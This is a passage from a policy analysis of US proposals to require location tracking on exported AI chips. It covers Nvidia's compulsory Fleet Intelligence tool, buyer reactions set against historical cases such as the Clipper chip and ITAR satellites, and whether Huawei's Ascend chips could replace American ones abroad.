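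The investigation is hard to separate from the threat of a law because the same people were behind both. Scott endorsed adding the chip bills to the defence bill on the same day he questioned Huang. Most likely, Nvidia had its own commercial reasons to build a free monitoring tool, and scrutiny pushed it to make the tool compulsory. The prospect of legislation probably added to the pressure, but there is no good way to tell how much.

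The three explanations predict different things if the pressure eases:

| If Nvidia moved because of... | Congress drops the Act but scrutiny continues | Scrutiny ends but the Act still looks likely | Both fade |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Its own gain** | Keeps the requirement | Keeps it | Keeps it as long as officials might otherwise restrict sales |
| **The threat of a law** | Relaxes it | Keeps it | Relaxes it |
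| **Scrutiny of its compliance** | Keeps it | Relaxes it | Relaxes it |

Nvidia could relax the requirement without withdrawing it. The requirement has no start date, so Nvidia could delay enforcing it indefinitely, or it could define neoclouds narrowly and keep selling to those that never enrol. A published deadline, or a refusal to supply a neocloud that missed it, would be better evidence of commitment than the announcement.

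If the Act becomes law, Nvidia's motives will be harder to judge, since anything it does may be compliance. But if Commerce accepted inspections as a sufficient check and Nvidia still insisted on Fleet Intelligence, it would be doing more than the law requires, which would suggest that it gains from the tool.

In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang said he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling." He said smuggling was too complex for one company and asked for industry and government to work together. He did not say that Nvidia would lose customers by acting alone, or ask Congress for a uniform mandate that would also bind its rivals.

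Nvidia's record is consistent with a weaker version of the collective-action claim, that a vendor will not impose a check on its foreign buyers without pressure from outside the market. Until November 2026, Nvidia had the technology, a dominant position and a free product, but it still let customers decide whether to use it.

### The other American vendors

No law made Google track the AI chips in its own data centres either, but Google is in an easier position because it owns those chips. It benefits from knowing where they are and has no suspicious buyer to lose. Amazon has the same incentive for the chips it keeps, though that does not show it has built a similar system. Neither company has these advantages when it sells chips to customers who run them in their own buildings, so Google would then face the same choice as Nvidia.

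AMD and Intel are closer to the rival in the worked example, because they sell their chips outright. AMD's chips probably already contain the security hardware that a location check needs, so engineering should not be much of an obstacle. Nvidia's record does not show whether either company has set a similar condition for its foreign customers, and Huang did not say in his written testimony that any rival had.

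The argument's weakest premise is that buyers who distrust a governance feature would move to another American vendor. A neocloud that refused Fleet Intelligence and bought AMD chips instead would be direct evidence for this. If AMD or Intel advertised chips without tracking, that would show that a rival expected to win such sales. No case of either kind has been confirmed, so the premise is still an inference.

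A rival that wanted these customers would still have reasons not to advertise untracked chips. Lawmakers who had just spent days questioning Nvidia would probably next question any American company that offered such chips in Southeast Asia. The company would also need export licences for the region from the officials who are trying to stop diversion. It might do better to let buyers notice the difference themselves.

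Buyers have had little time to react to Nvidia's requirement. As of 6 December 2026 it was six days old and had no start date, so a neocloud that objected did not yet have to choose another supplier.

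## Whether buyers turn away from chips with such features

The trade groups predict that tracking features would drive foreign buyers to other suppliers. People discussing this prediction often confuse three things: a government raising a security concern for its own ends, such as promoting domestic chips; a buyer saying it is worried; and a buyer canceling an order because of the feature. Any of these can happen without the others. A worried buyer may keep ordering because no other chip is as good, and a buyer with no worries of its own may cancel because its government told it to.

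Only cancelled orders cost a vendor money, and they count as evidence against a governance feature only if the feature caused them. Such cancellations are the hardest to find, because companies rarely say publicly why they did not buy something.

### China's summons over the H20

In the best-known case, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 chip. The regulator said unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia could already track its chips and disable them remotely (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). It also cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking on exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

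No law required the H20 to have a tracking feature, and the Chip Security Act had not advanced since May. Still, Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) attributes the regulator's intervention mainly to American plans for location verification. The White House's AI Action Plan had recommended exploring such features a week before the summons. A foreign government can therefore object to a governance feature while it is still a proposal, and a vendor may come under suspicion for a feature its chips lack.

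A summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs put the largest likely fine on the company at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. The greater danger was a formal cybersecurity review. China began reviewing the American memory-chip maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and ruled on 21 May that Micron had failed. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to stop buying from Micron, and private companies became cautious about buying from it too.

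### What happened to H20 orders

Nvidia's sales in China had collapsed before the summons. The table tracks its sales there of Hopper-generation data-centre chips, which include the H20.

| Quarter ending | Sales in China | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $4.6 billion | The US began requiring a licence in April |
| July 2025 | None | The US lifted its block in mid-July |
| October 2025 | About $50 million | China summoned Nvidia on 31 July; the US granted licences in August |
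| January 2026 | About $10 million | The US decided in December to allow H200 sales |
| April 2026 | None | The US licensed small numbers of H200s from February |

The American licence rule caused the first drop. It also left Nvidia with a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20s and purchase commitments, according to Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*. The summons can help explain only why sales did not recover after the US changed its policy.

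In late August 2025 Nvidia estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s to China that quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved, Fortune (2025) reported. It sold about $50 million, or 1% to 2.5% of that. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said that large orders never materialised, which TrendForce attributed to geopolitical tension and growing competition. Some of the uncertainty came from Washington, which wanted 15% of the proceeds from approved sales but had not published a rule requiring it by late August.

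Chinese officials also had motives unrelated to tracking. Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips* cites a Financial Times report that three agencies discouraged H20 purchases because they found remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, "insulting". Lutnick had said the US wanted China to keep using America's fourth-best AI chip. Notebookcheck dates the remarks to 15 July and reports that, within a week, the internet regulator told companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba to halt new H20 orders on security grounds. If those dates are right, the halt began more than a week before the summons. Officials may have already decided to stop the purchases out of anger, or to help Chinese chipmakers, and then given security as the official reason.

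China's official guidance most strongly discouraged using H20s for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). That fits a sincere security concern better, since a government that only wanted to promote Chinese chips would have less reason to single out such work. Both motives were probably present.

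The companies themselves seem to have wanted the chips. In the week of the summons, Reuters reported that strong Chinese demand had led Nvidia to order 300,000 more H20s from TSMC, according to Deutsche Welle. TechRadar reported that Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance were reluctant to switch fully to Chinese chips because Nvidia's performed better. Kress said that Nvidia's Chinese customers wanted to be sure their own government approved, and PC Gamer noted that ByteDance was reportedly still waiting for chips it had ordered in July. Companies did hold off and cut orders, Tom's Hardware reported, but in response to officials. The H20 case is therefore only weak evidence that buyers left because of their own fears, though it is good evidence that a suspicious government can reduce a vendor's sales.

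Beijing went on to discourage other American chips. *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges* (Gordon, 2025) reports that China's internet regulator asked leading technology companies in September 2025 to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip, days after China found that Nvidia had broken Chinese antitrust law. When the US licensed some H200 sales in February 2026, China was again part of the obstacle. Nvidia reported for the quarter to April that it had earned nothing from those licences and did not know whether China would let the chips in. A policy this broad would probably have kept most H20s out even if no American lawmaker had proposed a location check.

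A mandate could still do harm in China by giving officials a real feature to object to. But Nvidia has little to lose there now. Its November 2026 forecast assumed no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). It could lose future sales, since Huang has described China as a $50 billion opportunity. Nvidia has grown without that market, though, and its total revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was double that of a year earlier.

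China is also a poor guide to how the buyers who matter most for the Chip Security Act would react. The legal sales the Act might put at risk are mostly to countries such as Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and India, whose governments have no domestic chipmaker like Huawei to protect.

### Reactions to Nvidia's tracking requirement

Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds offers a more direct but very recent test. The early Chinese reaction was mild. 快科技's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026) told readers not to think of the tool as a GPS locator built into the GPU or a remote shutdown system. On 3 December a reporter asked the foreign ministry about Huang's closed-door hearing in Congress. According to Beijing News, the spokeswoman, Mao Ning, did not mention tracking and replied that she did not know the details and that China's position on US chip controls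 was consistent.

Chinese officials had objected more strongly to limits on access to computing power. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in mid-November China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the US enforced its new curbs on renting AI chips remotely. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia would lose more from those curbs than from a check that the chips are in Malaysia.

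Cloud companies abroad have made a similar distinction. In early November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was telling data-centre partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). A Singaporean group said that strict enforcement would "definitely hurt business", because it was hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States. Its financial worry is about a limit on customers rather than a chip feature. Several kinds of stricter rules are now reaching these companies at once, so if some of them buy fewer Nvidia chips in 2027, it will be difficult to attribute the drop to the tracking tool.

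Prices suggest that demand remains strong even where the risk is greatest. In October, a rack-scale system of Nvidia's B300 chips sold for about $600,000 on the international market and about $2.8 million in China, according to Financial Times sources quoted by Sputnik. Some Chinese buyers were paying nearly five times the international price for chips that their own regulators had spent a year warning them about. In November, a reporter asked Mao about reports that China's Northwestern Polytechnical University had bought several H200s. She said she was not aware of the case, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026).

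International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that resells Nvidia systems, set up its Asia-Pacific hub in Malaysia. Its vice president of global sales, Richard Rudometkin, told Martin that the new US licensing rules were "another hurdle" and risked "vilifying an entire region", because customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance. He was much happier about Fleet Intelligence, saying that if promising to install it would help win approvals, "then, by all means, we're going to do it."

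Rudometkin speaks for a reseller, which earns money when a sale goes through and does not have to use the software afterwards, so his customers might feel differently. But his reasoning would apply to many of them, because a buyer that needs a US licence might get no Nvidia chip without the monitoring tool. Such a buyer would see the tool as a help, though it would see it as a burden if it could get an unmonitored chip instead.

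Malaysia's government has also put access to American chips first. On 24 November it urged the country's data centres to cut ties with seven companies, apparently including Megaspeed, that the US had just added to a trade blacklist (Goh 2026, *US AI chip blacklist*). Malaysia was not responding to a tracking feature, and it urged the data centres rather than ordering them. But a government that feared American control more than it valued American chips would probably not have helped enforce the blacklist within days.

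### Europe, the Gulf and India

Governments outside the United States have expressed unease about depending on American technology, and some have begun to address this in their purchasing rules. In October 2025 the European Commission opened a tender for cloud services worth up to €180 million over six years. Its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* scores bidders partly on where their hardware comes from and who controls the firmware. The supply chain counts for 20% of the sovereignty score, more than any other item. A European cloud company could lose points for using American chips, but the framework does not ban those chips, and it covers foreign control in general, not location checks.

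European buyers still chose Nvidia when performance mattered most. JUPITER, Europe's first exascale supercomputer, opened in Germany in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. The European Union had been funding its own processors since 2018, partly to reduce this dependence, but had no accelerator suitable for JUPITER.

Gulf buyers have accepted explicit American oversight. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements. G42's chief executive had told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company was removing Chinese hardware to keep its American partners. In January 2025 India's government announced that companies had offered 18,693 AI chips to its subsidised computing scheme, nearly 13,000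 of them Nvidia H100s.

General distrust of American control has not stopped these buyers from placing large orders. But none of them had to accept a compulsory check on the chip itself, so their purchases do not show how they would respond to one.

Nvidia's accounts don't show that foreign buyers are turning away. Customers with headquarters outside the United States spent about $18.5 billion in the quarter to April 2025 and about $18 billion in the same quarter a year later, despite the loss of China. Their share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 42% to 22% because total revenue nearly doubled. The figures are based on where Nvidia's direct customers have their headquarters, which may not be where the chips end up.

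### The Clipper chip and encryption exports

Older cases are useful because buyers had years to respond. In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but left a copy of each chip's key with two government agencies, so that investigators with legal authority could listen in. Using the chip was voluntary, and AT&T built it into a phone-security device that cost over $1,000.

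In a 1994 Time/CNN poll, 80% of Americans asked opposed the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access. That summer the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* that a user could disable the government's access while keeping the encryption. The FBI bought about 9,000 of AT&T's devices to get the market started, as Whitfield Diffie and Susan Landau recount in *Privacy on the Line* (1998). Few private buyers followed, and the government gave up on the chip within a few years.

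The Clipper chip is the best example of buyers rejecting a feature because of what it did, which was to put a backdoor in their encryption. They could legally get encryption without one, sometimes for free. Even in this case, it is unclear how many sales the backdoor lost, because few people wanted a $1,000 phone-security device of any kind.

US export limits on encryption, by contrast, gave foreign buyers a reason to look elsewhere, because they made the American product worse. For most of the 1990s, American companies could sell strong encryption at home, but the mass-market software they exported could generally use keys of only 40 bits. That allows about 1.1 trillion keys, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit key in eight days using spare time on about 120 workstations.

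Foreign companies filled the gap left by US export limits on encryption. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations*. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) put American companies' losses at a few hundred million dollars a year at least. Two years later the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, predicted losses of $35 billion to $96 billion over five years. The US relaxed most of the limits in January 2000, so nobody could test the institute's prediction.

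Lotus Notes, software from this period, came closer to having a governance feature. To export it with stronger encryption, Lotus gave the US government 24 bits of each 64-bit key, so American agencies had to guess only the other 40. In 1997 a Swedish newspaper reported that Sweden's parliament and tax authority were using this version, which alarmed Swedish politicians. Their concern was well founded, but there is no good figure for how many customers Lotus lost.

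### Satellites without American parts

The clearest example of foreign companies selling products as free from American rules comes from the satellite industry. In October 1998 Congress moved commercial satellites onto the list of weapons governed by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), after American companies helped China investigate failed rocket launches. From March 1999 a foreign customer needed the State Department's approval to buy an American satellite, or even a European one with an American part, and could no longer expect permission to launch it on a cheap Chinese rocket.

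The French company Alcatel, whose space business later became Thales Alenia Space, responded with an "ITAR-free" satellite. About half a dozen were launched on Chinese rockets between 2005 and 2012, mostly for operators in China and Hong Kong, with one for Indonesia. A survey by the Commerce Department and the Air Force Research Laboratory, *Defense Industrial Base Assessment: U.S. Space Industry* (2007), found that American companies blamed ITAR for about $600 million a year in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, later put the loss at $21 billion between 1999 and 2009. Both figures rely on companies' own estimates of their losses, and those companies had an interest in looser rules. Demand for satellites also slumped after the telecoms crash of 2000.

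These buyers left because export limits brought delay, uncertainty and the ban on Chinese launches. American satellites had no new feature that spied on buyers or let someone else switch the satellites off. A location check on chips would encourage buyers to stay if it made licences quicker, but could drive them away, as ITAR did, if it added months of paperwork.

Products sold as "ITAR-free" also proved hard to keep free of controlled parts. In 2013 the American supplier Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million to settle State Department charges that included exporting controlled components, some of them for Chinese satellites, without the right licences. Thales Alenia stopped offering its "ITAR-free" product. Congress let the president loosen the rules that same year, and most commercial satellites left the weapons list in 2014.

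### Sales after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency collected data from large American internet companies. His revelations gave buyers detailed evidence of US surveillance, which was a much stronger reason for suspicion than anyone has about location checks on chips.

In a Cloud Security Alliance survey that summer, 56% of members outside the United States said they were less likely to use an American cloud company, but only 10% had cancelled a project with one. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation used the survey in *How Much Will PRISM Cost the U.S. Cloud Computing Industry?* (2013) to predict that American cloud companies would lose $22 billion to $35 billion over three years. They may have grown more slowly than they would have otherwise, but they did not shrink.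 Amazon's cloud revenue rose from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $7.9 billion in 2015.

The survey allows a rough test of the worked example, in which each vendor loses 5 in sales abroad under a common rule, plus up to 10 more if suspicious buyers refuse the feature. If those buyers behaved like the survey's respondents, about 18% of the worried ones (10 out of 56) would leave. Each vendor would then lose 6.8, well below the break-even point of 14, and earn about 107. But the survey took place only weeks after the first disclosures, and some worried customers probably left later, when their contracts ended.

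Some losses can be traced to the disclosures. In June 2014 the German government announced that it would end a contract with Verizon, citing the links the disclosures had revealed between foreign intelligence agencies and companies. It had a good domestic alternative in Deutsche Telekom, which took over the work. Cisco's case is less clear. Its orders from China fell 18% in the quarter to October 2013, and executives said the disclosures had made some customers hesitate. But orders from India and Mexico also fell 18%, and those from Brazil and Russia fell by more, which suggests that weak emerging economies were a large part of the cause.

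China's government did more lasting damage to Cisco. Reuters reported in 2015 that a central purchasing list for state bodies had included 60 Cisco products in 2012 and none by late 2014. By then, officials had a serious security reason to drop Cisco, and they also had Chinese suppliers such as Huawei to favour. Both were also true in the H20 case.

### Anti-theft locks on phones

In 2014 Minnesota and then California passed laws requiring new smartphones to have a kill switch, which could make a stolen phone useless and was far more intrusive than a location check. California's Senate Bill 962 applied to phones made from July 2015 and sold in the state, wherever the maker was from. The wireless industry's trade association had warned, much as the chip industry does now, that hackers could abuse such a function. In April 2014 the association changed course, and companies including Apple,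 Samsung and Huawei promised to provide anti-theft tools voluntarily.

Buyers did not visibly shift to phones without the lock. Global smartphone shipments rose by about 10% in 2015, according to the market researcher IDC, but the laws covered only part of the market, so that growth does not measure their effect.

Apple's experience is more informative because it acted before any law required it to. It introduced Activation Lock in September 2013, and iPhone sales rose from 150 million that fiscal year to 169 million the next. A June 2014 report from New York's attorney general found that robberies involving Apple products in New York City had fallen by 19% in the first five months of 2014, while thefts of Samsung devices had risen by more than 40%. Thieves may have switched to the brand without the lock, as smugglers might if only Nvidia's chips carried a location check.

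The phone comparison applies only partly to chips, because the phone's owner controlled the lock, could turn it off and benefited from it directly. A chip's location check mainly benefits the exporter and the US government, even if Fleet Intelligence also gives customers maintenance data.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Did buyers have a good alternative? | Did the rule bind every seller? | What caused the lost sales? |
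|---|---|---|---|
| **Clipper chip, 1993** | Yes, including free software | No, it was voluntary | Largely the feature, but demand was small |
| **Encryption limits, 1990s** | Increasingly, from foreign companies | American exporters only | A weaker product, because of export limits |
| **Satellites, 1999–2014** | Yes, from Europe | American makers, and foreign ones using American parts | Export limits |
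| **Snowden, 2013** | Sometimes, as in Germany | There was no rule | Surveillance in some cases, government policy and weak economies in others |
| **Phone locks, 2014** | Few, and none in the states with laws | Yes, within those states | No clear loss |
| **H20, 2025** | Chinese chips, which performed worse | There was no rule | US export limits first, then Chinese government policy |

Vendors' losses tracked the quality of the alternatives more closely than the strength of buyers' suspicion. Cloud customers had strong reasons to distrust American companies in 2013, but most stayed. Satellite buyers had no comparable fear, yet some switched to a French company that offered something nearly as good with less trouble.

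Like the satellite rules, a mandate on AI chips would bind American vendors but not Huawei. It would resemble the phone laws only for buyers who see no acceptable chip outside the rule. For countries that can legally buy from both American and non-US vendors, the number of cancelled orders will depend mostly on whether a non-US vendor can supply enough good chips to replace the American ones.

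## Whether Huawei and other non-US makers could take the sales

When a buyer turns down an American AI chip because of a location check, another maker can take the sale only if its chip is fast enough for the buyer's work, available in quantity, compatible with the buyer's software and lawful to use. Huawei comes closest to meeting these conditions. It makes hundreds of thousands of Ascend chips a year, but Chinese companies want more than it can supply, and as of August 2026 it had not yet completed a confirmed export of them to a foreign AI data centre.

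### Speed, memory and price

The 910C, Huawei's main AI chip, joins two processors in one package. Huawei launched the 950PR, one of two versions in its newer 950 series, in China in March 2026, according to Patrick's *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (2026). The other version, the 950DT, has faster memory and is designed for training models and generating text. The 960DT should follow in the first quarter of 2027, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). That is three quarters earlier than Huawei had planned.

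The table gives rounded peak figures. Most come from the companies' own announcements, but those for the 910C are analysts' estimates.

| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | H100-equivalents | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ascend 910C** | 1,600 | 0.8 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| **Ascend 950DT** | 1,000 | 0.5 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| **Ascend 960DT (due early 2027)** | 2,000 | 1 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
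| **Nvidia H200** | 2,000 | 1 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| **Nvidia B300** | 5,000 | 2.5 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |
| **Nvidia Rubin** | 17,500 | 9 | 288 GB | 22 TB/s |

On paper, one B300 matches the 8-bit performance of three 910Cs or five 950DTs. This comparison overstates the older 910C's usefulness for training relative to the 950DT, because the 910C's figure counts only whole-number arithmetic. Developers now train many models with 8-bit numbers that have a fractional part, which the 950 series handles and the 910C does not.

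Huawei is closer to Nvidia on memory bandwidth. When a model generates text, the chip must repeatedly read the model's parameters from memory, so bandwidth often limits speed more than arithmetic does. The 960DT would have slightly more bandwidth than a B300, but by the time it arrives it will be competing with Rubin, which has more than twice as much. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated, on a somewhat different measure, that Nvidia's best chip was five times as powerful as Huawei's. He expected the gap to reach 17 times by late 2027.

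Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of its 910C chips and can perform about 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with about 180 quadrillion for Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. In 2025 the Financial Times put the price of a CloudMatrix at about $8.2 million, while Nvidia's system cost around $3 million. At those prices, Huawei's customers paid about 60% more for the same computing power.

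They also needed about 2.3 times as much electricity for it. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra power for one CloudMatrix would cost about $280,000 a year, which is small compared with the purchase price. The extra power matters more where a data centre can't get a bigger grid connection, because the same connection would support less than half as much computing.

These prices are more than a year old, and Huawei could offer a foreign government a discount to win a first sale. But at list price, a neocloud that switched to Huawei's Ascend chips would struggle to match the rental prices of competitors using Nvidia chips. A ministry that wants to run an existing model on its own premises could more easily accept a slower, more expensive system, because it has no competitors.

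### How many chips Huawei can make

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2026 vary widely. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that the company planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line. A die is a single piece of processed silicon, and each 910C contains two. In March 2026 Reuters reported that Huawei planned to ship about 750,000 950PRs during the year. SemiAnalysis estimated that Chinese memory production would support only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.

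| Estimate for 2026 | Conversion | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited by Chinese memory** | 250,000 910Cs × 0.8 | 200,000 |
| **950PR plan alone** | 750,000 × 0.5 | 375,000 |
| **910C plan alone** | 600,000 × 0.8 | 480,000 |
| **All 1.6 million dies, as 910Cs** | 800,000 × 0.8 | 640,000 |

The lowest figure is probably too low, since Voronoi's data show Huawei shipping 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025 alone. American officials have underestimated the company before. The head of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, but Huawei's fourth-quarter shipments would equal about 165,000 910Cs. Even the highest figure, 640,000 H100-equivalents, is only about what Nvidia shipped every three weeks in late 2025.

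Part of Huawei's output in 2025 used dies stockpiled from TSMC. CSIS estimated that TSMC made more than 2 million Ascend dies for companies that passed them to Huawei, before TSMC discovered the arrangement and stopped. Huawei now depends on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines and must use slower methods that produce more defective chips.

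Memory also limits how many AI chips Huawei can make. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right next to the processor. Samsung and SK Hynix, both South Korean, make most of it, and the US has restricted its sale to China since December 2024. Each Huawei 910C needs eight stacks. SemiAnalysis based its figure of 250,000 chips on its expectation that the Chinese company CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026.

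Huawei has announced its own memory for the 950 series, but its shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has continued. Peddie (2026) reported in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei admitted at its September conference that supply could not keep up with demand. Stan (2026) reported in *HBM smuggling* that in November 2026 Huawei was telling some clients to find their own HBM, and that smugglers were bringing it into China through Hong Kong and inside decoy processors. A foreign government is unlikely to buy a data centre if it has to find the memory itself.

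Chinese customers could buy every AI chip Huawei makes. Patrick reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have bought the 950PR and that DeepSeek runs its latest models on the 950 series. Gerke writes in *Huawei Ascend 950DT* that DeepSeek is also planning a gigawatt-scale cluster. If each chip needed as much power as one in a CloudMatrix, a one-gigawatt cluster would hold about 690,000 chips, more than the 600,000 910Cs Huawei planned to make in 2026.

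The Chinese government also wants its own companies to have these chips. Huawei might still export some, because foreign sales would help its reputation and China's diplomacy. But every chip sent to Malaysia is one fewer for a Chinese company that has no legal way to buy Nvidia's best chips.

### The cost of leaving CUDA

Most AI software runs on Nvidia chips through CUDA, a programming platform that Nvidia released in 2007. Few developers write CUDA code directly. They usually write in a framework such as PyTorch, which breaks a model into standard operations and passes each one to a kernel, a small program tuned for the chip. Huawei has an equivalent of CUDA, CANN, and an extension that lets PyTorch use it.

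A buyer who switches can therefore keep much of its code, but its engineers have to handle whatever the framework does not cover. They have to rewrite custom kernels and replace the software that coordinates thousands of chips. They also have to check that the new system gives the same results, because small differences in how chips round numbers can build up over weeks of training. Even engineers who know CUDA well need time to learn how to find faults on Ascend.

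How hard it is to switch to Huawei's Ascend chips depends on what the buyer does with them. Running a popular open model is easiest, because Huawei or volunteers have often already converted it. Training a new model is much harder. The Financial Times reported that DeepSeek tried to train one on Ascend chips in 2025 but went back to Nvidia's after persistent technical problems, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. DeepSeek kept using Ascend chips to run the model.

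Ascend chips can still be used for large-scale training. In May 2025 Huawei researchers described training a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend chips, using 30% of the chips' theoretical speed, though they had the advantage of working for the company that designed the hardware. Huawei has also promised to make CANN open source, and the 950 series supports a style of programming closer to CUDA's. Huawei wants Ascend chips to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026).

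The cost of switching chips is largely fixed, so it deters small buyers more. Suppose moving a company's software takes ten engineers one year and costs $3 million. That would add 3% to a $100 million order but 60% to a $5 million one. A small foreign neocloud also risks losing customers, because each would have to do some of this work and could rent Nvidia chips elsewhere.

A new government project would lose less by choosing Huawei because it may have no CUDA code yet. Huawei can also supply the chips, software and engineers together, which makes such projects its best opportunity abroad.

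### The US warning about Ascend chips

On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D chips could break US export rules. Its press release first said that using them "anywhere in the world" was a violation, but the department later removed those words.

American rules cover some foreign products made with US technology or equipment. Huawei is on a US trade blacklist, so a company needs a licence to make such products for it. The department presumes that the companies behind these Ascend chips had no licence, in which case making or transferring the chips was a violation. An older rule, General Prohibition 10, forbids anyone to buy, use, finance or service a product while knowing that such a violation has occurred. The department's public warning made it harder for a buyer to claim ignorance.

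The warning is guidance on General Prohibition 10, an existing rule that would still be binding if the department withdrew the guidance. Penalties for breaking the rule can include fines, prison and the loss of access to American exports. For a company that also buys Nvidia chips, losing that access would probably be the most serious penalty.

It is unclear whether the US would punish a foreign government. No government had openly tested the warning as of September 2026, according to *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026). The department did not name the 950 series, which came later, but the same argument would apply if SMIC made those chips with American equipment. Renting the chips might not avoid the prohibition, because it covers use as well as purchase.

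China's commerce ministry said in May 2025 that anyone who carried out or helped carry out the US measure against Huawei's Ascend chips might be breaking Chinese law. A multinational company could therefore face legal trouble in China for refusing the chips and in the US for using them.

The warning makes a mandate less costly for American vendors, since buyers who would prefer Huawei may be afraid to buy from it. But it could also strengthen the suspicion that drives buyers away, because a government that dislikes American control over its chips may object even more to being told which Chinese chips it can use.

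### What Huawei has achieved abroad

Huawei tried unsuccessfully for more than a year to sell Ascend chips in the Gulf and Southeast Asia, according to Pixel Magazine's *Huawei disputa centros de dados de IA no Egipto e agita Washington* (2026). Huawei's prospects improved in the second half of 2026.

| Place | How far it has gone | Reason for choosing Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| **Malaysia** | Government evaluating the 910C in September 2026, with nothing signed | More control over national data |
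| **Egypt** | Huawei bid in August 2026; Egypt later announced a large data centre using Nvidia technology | An outside analyst suggests speed and probably price |
| **South Korea** | Launch planned for the last quarter of 2026 | No buyer named; demand for alternatives to Nvidia is rising |
| **Latin America** | Huawei was studying it in June 2026, with no timeline | No buyer named |
| **Overseas cloud customers** | Service on sale since 30 November 2026 | No buyer named |

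None of the reported reasons mentions a location check or any other governance feature.

Malaysia comes closest to supporting the trade groups' prediction. Its 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) AI project, managed by the state-linked Telekom Malaysia, is meant to keep sensitive government information within the country, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*. A government with that aim might well object to a chip that reports to an American company. But someone familiar with the government's discussions told Bloomberg that the government regarded the choice as purely commercial, as Сизов (2026) reported in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has said that the country does not want merely to consume foreign technology.

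Malaysia was considering Huawei more than two months before Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for neoclouds, so the requirement cannot have caused its interest. But American lawmakers had been discussing tracking for over a year, which could have had some influence. Malaysia has backed away from Huawei before. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a plan to install 3,000 Huawei AI servers, and her office withdrew the statement a day later.

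The project would be small by Nvidia's standards. If Malaysia spent the whole budget on CloudMatrix systems at the 2025 price, it would get about 60, with 23,000 chips, or 18,500 H100-equivalents. The real number would be lower, because the budget also has to pay for the rest of the project. No one has said how many chips Malaysia might buy (Wang 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*).

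In Egypt, Huawei offered to supply 2,008 chips and finish building within 12 months. Of these, 1,408 would be 950DTs for training, and the other 600 would be a mix of 950DTs and older 910Bs for running models. Pixel Magazine estimates that the chips together would equal a few hundred of Nvidia's best GPUs. That fits the speeds in the table, because if all 2,008 were 950DTs, they would match about 400 B300s. *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* (Adeli, 2026) argues that Egypt needs computing power quickly and that Huawei would provide it faster than an American company, and probably for less.

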